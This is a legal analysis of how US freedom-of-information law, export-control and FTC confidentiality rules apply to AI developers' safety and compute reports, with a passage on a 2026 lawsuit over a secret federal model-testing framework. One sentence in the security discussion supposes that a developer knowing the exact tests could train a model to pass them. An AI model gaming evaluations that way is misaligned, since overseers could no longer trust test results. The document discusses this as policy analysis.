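The Department of Justice's list *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (July 2026) includes the export licence clause. It also includes the Defense Production Act's protection for filings with the committee that reviews foreign takeovers, based on one unpublished ruling by a South Carolina district court. Section 705(d) of the same Act is not on the list, but this proves little by itself, because the list omits both statutes that courts have rejected and statutes that no court has considered.

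The Department of Justice's *Statutes Used by Federal Departments and Agencies in Conjunction with Exemption 3* for fiscal year 2025 lists four occasions on which the Commerce Department relied on Section 705(d) to refuse a request, compared with 64 for the export licence clause. It marks with an asterisk each statute that a federal court has approved for this purpose. Section 705(d) has no asterisk, so no court is known to have accepted it as a basis for refusal.

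Besides citing a qualifying statute, BIS must show that the withheld records fall within its terms. WorldECR (2025), a trade publication on export controls, reported that Judge John Bates refused to rule for BIS in a dispute over records about its blacklisting of the Chinese chipmaker YMTC. BIS had invoked the export-control statute but had not shown that it covered the withheld records. Survey answers would meet this requirement more easily, since BIS plainly obtained them under section 705, but an internal BIS memo about the AI industry might not meet it.

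The timing of the journalist's request could also matter, because the Act will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it. The D.C. Circuit's 2003 decision in *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* is a helpful precedent for BIS. An arms-control group had asked Commerce for data on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, and Commerce had released totals but withheld much of the detail. The export statute had lapsed when the request arrived, so the group argued that Exemption 3 did not apply. The judges rejected this argument as "formalistic logic". But in that case the President had kept the export rules going by executive order, and Congress had re-enacted the statute while the case was pending. Without a similar order, a lapse of the Defense Production Act would leave BIS in a weaker position. A district court in Washington held in 1979 that the secrecy statute must be in force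 on the day the requester files.

If a court accepted Section 705(d) as an Exemption 3 statute, the journalist would get none of the survey answers, even the harmless ones. BIS has an arguable case, but *Kreps* makes it risky, so a sensible government lawyer would also plead Exemption 4.

### Exemption 4: three conditions

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and, separately, confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person. Most cases concern the second, much wider category, because federal courts define "trade secret" narrowly under FOIA. According to the Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 4, the leading definition requires a secret and valuable plan, formula, process or device that a company uses to make its goods and that relates directly to production. Facts about how the finished product performs do not count, so the D.C. Circuit refused trade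 secret status to data on the physical characteristics of airbags. A developer's recipe for its training data would easily qualify. Total compute probably would not, because it shows the scale of the process but not the method.

Courts give the word "commercial" its ordinary meaning, but in borderline cases they disagree about how closely the information must relate to trade. Judge Johnstone (2025) gave the strictest recent answer in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor*, writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. A non-profit news organisation had asked for several years of reports in which federal contractors counted their employees by job category, sex and race. The Labor Department withheld 16,755 reports from 4,141 contractors that objected, and five of those contractors served as test cases.

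One of them, the security company Allied Universal, argued that it sells hours of guarding, so the number of guards on its payroll shows how much it can sell. The court rejected this argument because wages, schedules, work locations and overheads also affect the company's sales and profits, and the reports contained none of them. It found that headcount alone had only an indirect connection with the exchange of goods or services, and that several years of headcount did not make the connection more direct. The court ordered the department to release the reports. It added that the risk of competitive harm is irrelevant to whether information is commercial.

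The journalist would rely most on this ruling. Compute resembles headcount in that both are quantities of input from which an outsider cannot work out sales or profits.

**Obtained from a person.** A "person" includes a company, and the information need not concern the company that supplied it. If a cloud provider told BIS how much capacity a developer had rented, BIS could withhold the figure to protect the developer. The condition excludes information that the government creates itself. In a 1969 case, a consumer organisation asked for the results of tests that government staff had run on hearing aids. The court held that the results did not come from a person outside the government, because the manufacturers had supplied only the hearing aids. The same reasoning would apply if federal testers red-teamed a model. Exemption 4 would cover the test results in the developer's survey answers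 but probably not the government's results, even if both described the same weakness.

For 45 years, the meaning of "confidential" made Exemption 4 hard to use for compulsory reports. In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), the D.C. Circuit held that information was confidential if its release would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in the future, or would substantially harm the submitter's competitive position. In 1992, the same court limited this test to information that companies had to provide. For voluntary submissions, it asked only whether the company customarily kept the information private.

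The Supreme Court abandoned the harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much money individual shops took in through the food stamp programme. The court looked up "confidential" in dictionaries from the 1960s, when Congress passed FOIA, and found that it meant private or secret, with no mention of competitive harm. The court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

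The words "at least" leave open whether a promise of secrecy is essential. The court did not need to decide, because the Agriculture Department had long promised the shops secrecy. Since then, lower-court judges in Washington have generally treated the lack of a promise as one factor among several, while some judges elsewhere have assumed that a promise is necessary and then found an implied one. Lower courts broadly agree, however, that a submitter loses its claim if the agency announces in advance that it will publish the information.

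The open question would make little difference to our journalist's request, because BIS's regulation treats every survey answer as confidential, which is about as clear an assurance as an agency can give. A developer that shared test results under an informal arrangement would have more reason to worry about disclosure, particularly if the paperwork mentioned that FOIA might apply. One court in California treated a reference to FOIA on a loan form as a warning that the information could be disclosed.

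BIS would still need evidence of how this particular developer treats the information, beyond general knowledge of the industry. Several agencies have lost on this point because they sent the court unsworn letters from companies. In practice the government can hardly win on it without help from the developer, which would have to supply a sworn statement about who has access to the figures, whether staff and contractors sign confidentiality agreements, and whether it has ever published such figures.

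### The foreseeable-harm rule

Competitive harm became relevant again through the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016, which allows an agency to withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. This rule does not apply to Exemption 3. It does apply to Exemption 4, but it is hard to say what interest that exemption protects.

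In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that Exemption 4 protects the submitter's commercial and financial interests, so an agency must show foreseeable harm to those interests to withhold information. Charles Seife, a science journalist, had asked the Food and Drug Administration for its files on the approval of a muscular dystrophy drug made by Sarepta Therapeutics. The company kept the disputed information under strict confidentiality rules because it would have been highly valuable to competitors. The court found that the FDA had shown foreseeable harm, and the agency kept the material secret.

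A district judge in Washington had already reached much the same view in 2019, and remarked that the new rule partly replaces the test the Supreme Court had just overturned. But the judge in *American Small Business League v. Department of Defense*, in the Northern District of California, took the opposite view. That case concerned about 2,000 pages on how Lockheed Martin and two other defence contractors used small businesses as suppliers. He reasoned that Exemption 4 protects the privacy of the information itself. Disclosure always destroys that privacy, so on this view the agency has almost nothing left to prove. In the workforce case, the Ninth Circuit ordered disclosure on other grounds and left the question undecided.

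The journalist would therefore face a trade-off between the two courts. The San Francisco court defines "commercial" more narrowly, but its harm rule may have very little force. The Washington court counts more information as commercial but requires a real explanation of the harm.

The beef case gives an example of a sufficient explanation in Washington. Tyson Foods had asked the Agriculture Department's food safety service to approve a climate-friendly label for a new brand, and had submitted a table of emission sources and an account of how it calculated its emissions. Environmental Working Group requested both documents. Judge Amit Mehta held that they were trade secrets, because Tyson could not have made beef for that label without them, and also confidential commercial information. To show harm, a Tyson executive had described in sworn statements how a competitor could use each document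 to reverse-engineer the programme, choose suppliers and reach the market sooner without paying for the research.

By then, Tyson had settled a separate lawsuit by promising not to make such climate claims for five years unless experts substantiated them. The judge held that the settlement changed nothing, because an agency must judge harm when it decides on the request, and later events it could not have anticipated do not undo a reasonable decision. This rule helps protect AI developers when courts are slow. If BIS refuses a request while a training run is still secret, its decision can survive even if the model is on sale by the time of the judgment. The rule does not help the developer in our imagined request, because BIS would be deciding in December 2026 or later about answers from early 2024, and would have to explain what harm releasing those old figures could still cause.

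### Notice to the company, and a suit to stop release

So far BIS has wanted to keep the answers secret. If it decided to release some of them, the developer would need a way to object.

Under Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan issued in 1987, an agency that thinks a request may require it to release commercial information that may be confidential must first notify the company that submitted it, give the company reasonable time to object, and consider the objection. If the agency overrules the objection, it must explain why in writing and set a release date that leaves the company time to go to court. The agency need not give this early notice if it already intends to withhold the records, but it must tell the company promptly if the requester sues.

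The order still uses the old test, which covers information whose release could reasonably be expected to cause substantial competitive harm. Read literally, it would not require notice for information that is merely private. A developer can reduce the risk of not being notified by marking its survey answers as confidential when it submits them.

A company that receives a notice should reply. In the workforce case, the Labor Department notified contractors through the Federal Register and then released the reports of every contractor that did not object. An AI developer that missed a single notice could lose the secrecy of its whole filing, although BIS would have far fewer companies to contact and could telephone them.

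If BIS overruled the developer's objection, the developer could sue to block the release, which is known as a reverse-FOIA suit. The rules come from *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), in which the carmaker tried to stop the government from releasing reports on its hiring of women and minorities. The Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions permit an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. A company therefore cannot block a release merely by showing that Exemption 4 applies. It must show that some other law forbids the release.

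The law usually considered here is the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business information without legal authority. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. The Act covers far more than trade secrets, including a company's operations and confidential statistics, and it does not expire. Companies cannot sue under it directly, but in *Chrysler* the Supreme Court allowed them to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, reasoning that a release that violates the Trade Secrets Act is unlawful.

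According to the Department of Justice's guide to such suits, the company bears the burden of showing why the information should stay secret. The judge normally reviews the file the agency had when it made its decision and asks whether that decision was arbitrary or unlawful, so evidence that the developer left out of its objection to BIS may come too late. The developer must also sue in the fairly short period between BIS's final decision to release the information and the release itself. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sunoco Pipeline L.P. v. DOT* (2021) follows one such suit, a pipeline operator's challenge to the release of its modelling data, which survived the government's motion to dismiss in September 2023.

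The scope of the Trade Secrets Act has become less certain since 2019. The D.C. Circuit had long held that the Act covers at least as much as Exemption 4, so agencies effectively had to withhold information that the exemption only permitted them to withhold. The Supreme Court then widened Exemption 4 by dropping the harm test, without mentioning the Act. If the Act did not widen as well, agencies can now choose whether to release some of the information covered by the exemption, and a submitter could not prevent the release. That information might well include compute figures for an old model that are still private but no longer of much value to a competitor.

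The Trade Secrets Act could also affect the 2016 foreseeable-harm rule, which does not apply where another law prohibits disclosure. If the Act prohibits the release of everything that Exemption 4 covers, the rule would never apply in Exemption 4 cases, and agencies would never have to show that disclosure would harm a submitter. That is a good reason to doubt that the Act prohibits so much. The Ninth Circuit noted the question in 2025 but did not answer it.

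An AI developer would also have an argument that Chrysler lacked, because section 705(d) forbids BIS to disclose survey answers without a finding about the national defence. Even if that clause does not meet the technical conditions of Exemption 3, it should still prevent BIS from choosing to release anything that Exemption 4 allows it to withhold.

### The four items

If Section 705(d) qualifies under Exemption 3, BIS can withhold everything the developer supplied. The four items differ only if it does not.

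**Total compute** is one of the safer items if the developer does not publish it. Confidentiality is easy to prove when a company has consistently declined to give the number. In San Francisco, the journalist would compare the compute figure with Allied Universal's guards. The government's best reply is that a compute figure describes one identifiable product, whereas a guard may work for any client. A figure for a planned run also indicates when a new model will reach the market, and the Ninth Circuit accepts forecasts of future business as commercial. This reply is strong before a run starts but weaker years after it ends.

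The harm from disclosure also depends on the figure's age. Competitors could adjust their own plans if they knew the size of a company's next training run. They would learn much less from the size of a run planned in early 2024, especially if outside researchers have already estimated it. A Washington court could reasonably ask BIS for more specific evidence of harm than a general statement about competition. So the journalist has some chance of obtaining the old figure but almost none of obtaining a current one.

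**Cluster location** is well protected from disclosure unless the public already knows the site, in which case it has no protection. In 2021, a Washington court rejected a confidentiality claim for a street address that a business had put on its own website. News outlets cover many large AI data centres before construction is finished, and a developer that held a press conference at the site cannot later claim that the address is confidential.

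A developer that quietly rents machines in another company's building has a much stronger case for keeping the location confidential. The location reveals a supplier, and courts have treated supply-chain details as commercial. In 2021, another Washington judge allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to withhold the names and locations of oil refineries that had asked for exemptions from fuel rules. The harm from disclosing an address is also easier to explain than the harm from disclosing compute, since an address is useful to a thief and goes out of date more slowly. An address that has stayed out of the public record is probably the best protected item in an old filing.

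**Red-team results** would probably be released in part. The developer can't claim confidentiality for results it has already published with the model. Unpublished results for a model on sale are commercial information under decisions that treat medical-device safety data and reports on a product's unfavourable qualities as commercial. They seem less like trade secrets because, like the airbag data, they describe what a product does. But a developer that retrains its model on the failures its testers find could argue, as Tyson did, that the tests are part of how it makes the product.

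The most serious reason to withhold a detailed account of a biological weapons test is that it might help someone build a weapon. Under *Seife*, however, withholding information under Exemption 4 requires harm to the company's commercial interests, so danger to the public doesn't count. BIS would have to argue that the details would also help competitors, or rely on Exemption 1, which covers information the government has properly classified for national security. Survey answers are not automatically classified, so an official would have to classify them first.

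Broad findings are harder to withhold than methods, because a statement that a model failed a test gives a rival little to copy. The developer would mostly fear embarrassment, and a Washington court has held that embarrassment does not make information commercial. Judge Mehta did not decide whether damage to a company's reputation can count as foreseeable harm when information meets the other tests for withholding. FOIA also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so the journalist might receive a page that shows the conclusion but has the procedure blacked out.

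**The bare fact that a company filed** is the most exposed of the four to disclosure. In a 2023 case about companies that had supplied a drug for federal executions, the D.C. Circuit held that the commercial consequences of disclosing a name do not by themselves make it commercial information, even though the suppliers had commercial reasons to stay anonymous. The refinery decision and a 2015 ruling that protected the identities of companies in a government security programme point the other way, but lower courts issued both before 2023.

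Section 705(d) may not cover the mailing list for BIS's AI survey, even if it covers the answers. BIS chose the recipients itself, so the list is arguably information that the government created rather than obtained. In the 2015 case, by contrast, the companies had given the government their names in order to join the programme.

BIS could refuse to confirm or deny that it holds any records about the company. Such a reply is lawful if the existence of the records is itself exempt information. The U.S. Department of Commerce counted six such replies by BIS in its 2024 report. Across the whole department, officials based such replies on Exemption 3 five times and on Exemption 4 only once. BIS would therefore again depend on Section 705(d), whose status is doubtful. A refusal would also look rather artificial for the best-known developers, since BIS has publicly described whom it surveyed and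 anyone who follows the industry could name most of them.

### Whether the 2019 test hides too much

The legal scholar Deepa Varadarajan has criticised the test in *Argus Leader* for keeping too much information from the public. A company can now protect information largely by keeping it secret, even if its release would not harm the company. Justice Breyer raised a similar concern in his separate opinion, writing that people use FOIA to examine the relationship between government and business, and that it should not become unavailable whenever both would prefer secrecy.

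When AI21 Labs stopped publishing its training compute, that change alone gave it a stronger claim to confidentiality for its next figure. As AI developers publish less, the law protects more of what they report to governments, so the public loses access to the information both from the companies and through freedom-of-information requests.

The main argument for withholding such reports is that agencies need candid submissions. The Supreme Court has given this reason, observing that companies are more willing to cooperate with federal programmes if they can trust the government with their information. The argument is strongest for voluntary reports, because a company that fears publication can stop sending them. It is weaker for compulsory surveys, although a worried company can still answer each question as narrowly as the wording allows. Judges have accepted the concern in principle but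 have not always accepted the evidence for it. In a 2022 case against the Federal Communications Commission, a Washington judge said it was reasonable to fear that companies would become less candid, but found the agency's account of the harm too vague to justify withholding.

That is roughly the right demand to make of BIS. An official who has read a developer's answers should be able to explain how a competitor would use the compute figure, but would find it much harder to explain why the public may not know that a model failed a safety test. Where courts enforce the 2016 rule this way, it answers much of Varadarajan's criticism. If the Ninth Circuit instead decides that the loss of secrecy is itself the harm, the rule will add almost nothing to the test she objects to.

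## Protect Democracy's 2026 lawsuit over the federal AI testing framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, is suing four federal offices for the text of a framework under which developers voluntarily give officials early access to their most capable models. This is the best-known lawsuit over federal AI records in 2026. Unlike the journalist in the example above, who wanted facts that a company had been compelled to report, Protect Democracy mainly wants rules that the government wrote.

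### What developers hand over, and on what terms

The framework comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers. Models above a certain threshold are "covered frontier models", and the head of the National Security Agency decides which ones qualify.

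A developer that takes part in the framework can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The developer also helps officials choose those partners, who get early access partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order does not specify whether "access" means using the model on the developer's own machines or receiving a copy of its weights, the loss of which would be far more damaging. Details leaked to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) do not settle the question. During the review, models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models nearly ready for release, and the framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers have also given the government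 confidential customer lists, according to the government's later explanation for withholding records.

The only confidentiality terms the government has published are in one phrase of the order, which makes access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". The framework is supposed to supply the details, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see it. A developer outside the process therefore cannot read the detailed terms before deciding whether to join, and the public cannot check whether those terms let one agency pass test results to another.

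The order expressly creates no enforceable rights, so developers cannot sue under it. Section 705(d) does not protect them either, because it covers only information obtained under the Defense Production Act. A developer would have to rely on a signed agreement, the Trade Secrets Act and Exemption 4. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* advises developers to insist on legal and technical protection against further dissemination before they make a model available.

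An older testing arrangement leaves much the same uncertainty. In August 2024 the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The announcement did not set out any confidentiality terms.

### The export-control action against Anthropic

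On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, BIS used its export-control powers against Anthropic. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), BIS issued a directive that led within ninety minutes to the worldwide suspension of public access to the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The complaint alleges that the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model. Anthropic could at first restore Mythos 5 only for "trusted partners", which government agencies had designated but not publicly named. BIS lifted the controls on 30 June. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted.

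The executive order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licensing or permit system. But the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that this clause does not address export controls, and considered a model designated for its advanced cyber capabilities a strong candidate for regulation. A developer that volunteers a model for testing may therefore be giving the government evidence for restricting it. People outside the process cannot tell whether the framework's "use" requirements forbid the government from using the evidence this way.

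### From the request to the refusal

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the finished version with industry. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also names Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among the companies taking part.

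Protect Democracy filed its requests on 7 August with BIS, the Treasury, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) lists six categories of records. Three cover the framework's text, the companies involved and its legal authority. The other three cover the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the administration launched in July to coordinate the repair of software flaws.

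The organisation also asked for expedited processing, which FOIA allows when a requester whose main work is informing the public shows an urgent need to do so. An agency has 10 days to decide whether to expedite. On 17 August the cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 working days to answer because of limited resources. BIS and the Treasury did not reply within the 10 days.

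On 1 September, Protect Democracy sued in the federal district court in Washington (No. 26-cv-3064) and asked the judge to order the release of all non-exempt records by the end of the month. Two weeks later, the organisation had received 132 pages from the Office of Science and Technology Policy. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost all of them were redacted. Marcus learned little from them except that Michael Kratsios, who directs the office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

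In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the legal authority for both programmes, documents identifying the trusted partners, and the terms of GOLD EAGLE as disclosed to AI companies. It dropped its request for lists of participating companies. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides had reached an agreement that month but the administration then declined to produce the key documents.

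The refusal came in a letter of 30 October, two months after Protect Democracy sued, which is quick by FOIA standards. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an account of the letter on an AI news site, says that the cyber director's office answered for all four defendants. The office withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages in full and said that it could not separate out any part for release.

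### What the index shows

An agency that withholds records in a lawsuit normally gives the requester a *Vaughn* index, which describes each record and the reason for withholding it without revealing the contents. The name comes from a 1973 case. As Bot Mutiny describes it, the October index contains the following:

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
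| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The dates show that officials were clearing trusted partners about five weeks before they finished the framework. The government cites the draft order as the record of the legal basis for both programmes. That draft includes a discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about authorities. The index lists no separate final document on the legal basis and no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms.

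Almost every FOIA case in the previous section was about protecting a company's information. But the government wrote the framework and the draft order, and it does not claim Exemption 4 for either. Releasing the framework would not expose a developer's trade secrets unless officials had copied them into the text. The other 28 records are harder to classify because officials chose the partners and wrote the messages, but the government says the names were derived from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted for national security purposes.

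Exemption 4 is a reasonable ground for withholding the names, because a customer list is ordinary commercial information and a message naming a developer's customers could reveal part of it. Protect Democracy can answer that the government's decision to approve a partner is not information obtained from a company. It can also cite the D.C. Circuit's 2023 ruling on the names of execution-drug suppliers. The government has the stronger argument if the messages reveal who buys from whom.

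### Exemption 1 and the "unclassified" remark

Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified under an executive order to protect national defence or foreign policy. Judges usually defer to a plausible explanation of the danger of disclosure, so requesters have difficulty defeating a valid claim.

Protect Democracy argues that the framework was never classified. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) points out that Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified benchmarking process but does not say that the framework should be classified. An official reportedly defended the secrecy in August by saying that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In the same month, The Next Web also reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not.

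The October letter instead states that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This wording resembles the standard for top secret information, "exceptionally grave damage". It would be odd to go through a top secret document at a staff-level meeting with industry, although the people present may have held clearances or seen only an unclassified version.

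Officials may also have classified the framework after Protect Democracy asked for it. The 2009 executive order on classification allows this, but only document by document and with a senior official directing the decision, so the judge could usefully ask when the framework was classified. The August remark does not settle the matter by itself, because it was an anonymous comment about the document's status and did not disclose its contents. Under D.C. Circuit precedent, the government loses its right to keep information secret through disclosure only if it has officially disclosed the same specific information.

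### Exemption 5 and documents shared with companies

Exemption 5 protects internal and interagency memos and letters that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. In this case the government invokes three privileges, which protect officials' deliberations before a decision, confidential legal advice, and communications with the President and close advisers.

The draft order is a typical candidate for withholding because officials wrote it before the President decided and it apparently reflects legal advice. Releasing it might also confuse readers about which authority the President finally relied on.

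The claim is much weaker for the framework. Since 1975, the Supreme Court has allowed agencies to withhold advice given before a decision as deliberation, but generally not the policy they then adopt. A framework that officials called complete and explained to companies looks like adopted policy. Officials also shared it outside the government. In a 2001 case about water rights, the Supreme Court refused to apply Exemption 5 to an agency's correspondence with Indian tribes that had their own interests at stake. AI developers also have a commercial interest in the rules for releasing their models.

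The presidential communications privilege is broader because it can protect final documents as well as drafts. But in 2013 a judge in Washington refused to apply it to an unclassified foreign aid directive that President Obama had circulated widely within the executive branch, and criticised the idea of governing by secret law. That ruling does not bind other judges, but its reasoning applies more strongly to a document that the government has shown to private companies.

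### Exemption 3 and the 2015 cybersecurity law

The government bases its Exemption 3 claim on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to tell the government about threats to computer systems. The Act protects "cyber threat indicators", such as a description of a software flaw, and "defensive measures", such as a technique for blocking an attack. When a company shares these under the Act, agencies must withhold them from requesters and have no discretion to release them. The clause that requires this also cites Exemption 3 by name, so it meets the technical conditions that Section 705(d) may fail.

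The government will have difficulty showing that the withheld records fall within the clause. The Act protects information that others share with the federal government, but the government wrote the framework itself. A passage that repeated a developer's account of a security flaw might qualify, but seven whole pages of procedure probably would not. The names of trusted partners are not obviously threat indicators or defensive measures either. The government could argue that giving defenders early access to a model is a defensive measure, but that would stretch the term, which the Act uses for technical steps to protect a system. The clause suits the flaw reports that companies send to GOLD EAGLE, which Protect Democracy did not request.

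No court appears to have ruled on any of these grounds by early December 2026. A judge may read withheld records in private, which would take little time for a seven-page framework. The judge could then also check the government's statement that it cannot release even part of the text. The White House has already published the framework's purpose and outline in the executive order, so releasing at least some sentences would probably be harmless.

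### A secret regulatory regime?

In its complaint, Protect Democracy calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime". It argues that Congress cannot oversee rules it has not seen, that an excluded company cannot find out why officials excluded it, and that secrecy could hide favouritism in the choice of partners. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies have read the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview.

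The government can reply that the framework is voluntary and that the order disclaims licensing. The export controls on Anthropic were also a separate legal action, so they do not prove that the framework is compulsory. But a developer deciding whether to cooperate knows that BIS can cut off access to its best models in an afternoon. This makes the framework less voluntary in practice than in law, which strengthens the case for publishing the rules.

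The security argument for secrecy also has some force. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model to choose its targets, and a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them. A declaration filed with Protect Democracy's (2026) lawsuit cites the opposite view from the official who established the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who argues that trusted, independent testing standards are worth more than any risk of disclosure to adversaries. That is debatable for the test questions, but the complaint expressly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds, and releasing the procedure, the legal basis and the secrecy terms would not reveal them. Of the information requested, the government has the best reason to withhold the names of trusted partners.

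### The confidentiality clauses before Congress

The 2015 cybersecurity law is temporary, like the Defense Production Act. It lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and was next due to expire on 30 September 2026. According to the complaint, the Senate's stopgap funding bill extended it to 11 December. The extension probably became law with the rest of that bill on 2 September. The House had separately approved an extension in July as part of its annual defence bill, according to a news report that Protect Democracy cites.

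If the 2015 Act lapsed, information already in government files would lose less protection than it would if the Defense Production Act lapsed, because the 2015 Act expressly keeps its protections in effect for information obtained before it expires. Every record in the October index dates from a period when the 2015 Act was in force, so the expiry date should not affect the lawsuit. A company that shared a flaw report during a new lapse would be less protected, because the government would have obtained the report after the Act expired.

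The 2015 Act also generally bars agencies from using the information a company shares under it to regulate that company's lawful activities, although the information can inform rules about cyber threats. Section 705(d) contains no such limit, and H.R. 7688 would not add one.

Congress could write similar protection into a law on AI testing. Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. Any such bill would have to name the kinds of information developers submit and cite Exemption 3. Copying the 2015 Act's confidentiality clause would not be enough, because model weights, compute figures and most red-team results are neither threat indicators nor defensive measures. The bill could also require the government to publish its testing procedures and confidentiality terms, so that developers could read them before handing over a model.

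## The 2026 FTC investigation and the sharing of reports with agencies, Congress and courts

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over documents about safety incidents. The FTC may not publish the companies' trade secrets, and it can refuse a FOIA request for the documents. But it may give copies to a state prosecutor, cannot withhold them from a congressional committee, and can use them as evidence against the company that supplied them. A company under investigation may worry more about these possibilities than about public disclosure.

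### What the FTC asked for

The FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Walker (2026) reported the investigation on 30 September in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. On 14 October the FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena an agency uses to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. Each demand was more than 50 pages long, according to an unnamed source cited by Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The FTC wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies.

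The marketing materials are relevant because the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, although it has no general power over AI safety. Its lawyers can compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with the company's incident files. Internal files may also contain more revealing information than a report that a company writes for a regulator.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). People at other AI companies received similar demands, but the agency did not name them. Executives may decline to answer questions if the answers could incriminate them personally, but a company has no such privilege and must produce its documents even if they are damaging. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the FTC (Stanciuc 2026, *FTC subpoenas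 OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

### Who else may read the FTC's files

Two sections of the FTC Act cover this material. Under section 6(f), the FTC has no "authority to make public any trade secret" or any confidential commercial information. Section 21, as printed in the U.S. Code, adds stricter rules for anything the FTC obtains by compulsion in an investigation. A custodian holds the documents and transcripts, and only authorised FTC staff may examine them without the company's consent, apart from the exceptions below. Section 21 also names FOIA and exempts the FTC from any duty to release the material, so a requester could not raise the doubts that surround Section 705(d). This protection also doesn't depend on Congress renewing it every few months.

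According to FTC guidance, a developer that voluntarily answers an FTC investigator's letter gets the same protection as one that waits for a subpoena, provided it marks the documents confidential. The protection is a little weaker if a developer volunteers a report outside any investigation. The FTC may decide that the report is not confidential, but it must give the company at least ten days' warning before publishing it. The company can then sue, and the report stays secret until the court rules on a request to delay its release.

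The exceptions for law enforcement are broad. The custodian may give copies to federal and state law enforcement agencies that certify they will keep the material confidential and use it only for official law enforcement purposes. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the agency to describe its investigation in the certificate and explain why the documents are relevant. The FTC sends the company a copy of the certificate unless the other agency asks it not to.

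These exceptions could matter to OpenAI. A group of state attorneys general sued the company on the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, alleging that it had misled users about the safety of its chatbot. The attorneys general could ask the FTC for OpenAI's documents, and OpenAI might not learn of the request until the documents appeared in the case.

Foreign agencies can also apply, but mainly if they are enforcing laws against fraud, deception or practices similar to those the FTC polices. The European Commission, which reportedly plans its own investigations of the two companies, would have to show that the EU AI Act fits that description. The FTC's power to share consumer protection files abroad ends on 30 September 2027 unless Congress extends it.

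It is much harder for agencies to get the files for policy work. BIS could not simply read Anthropic's compelled documents to decide whether AI models need new licensing controls, because that is not law enforcement. But BIS also investigates export violations, and it could give the certificate for that purpose. Its investigators would then have to keep what they learned from colleagues who write the licensing rules, and it would be hard to check that they did. The FTC Act also lets the FTC send evidence of federal crimes to the Attorney General. That could include evidence of unauthorised access to computers, if the incident files suggested that a person had committed a crime.

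If the FTC sues, the custodian can release the documents to the staff running the case. Before the staff disclose confidential material in court, the company must have a chance to ask the judge for a closed hearing or a protective order, which limits who may see the material. The judge decides, and a developer cannot expect a judge to keep the central evidence in a public trial secret. These rules also do not cover the company's own copies, so a private plaintiff who sues OpenAI can demand the same incident file directly from OpenAI.

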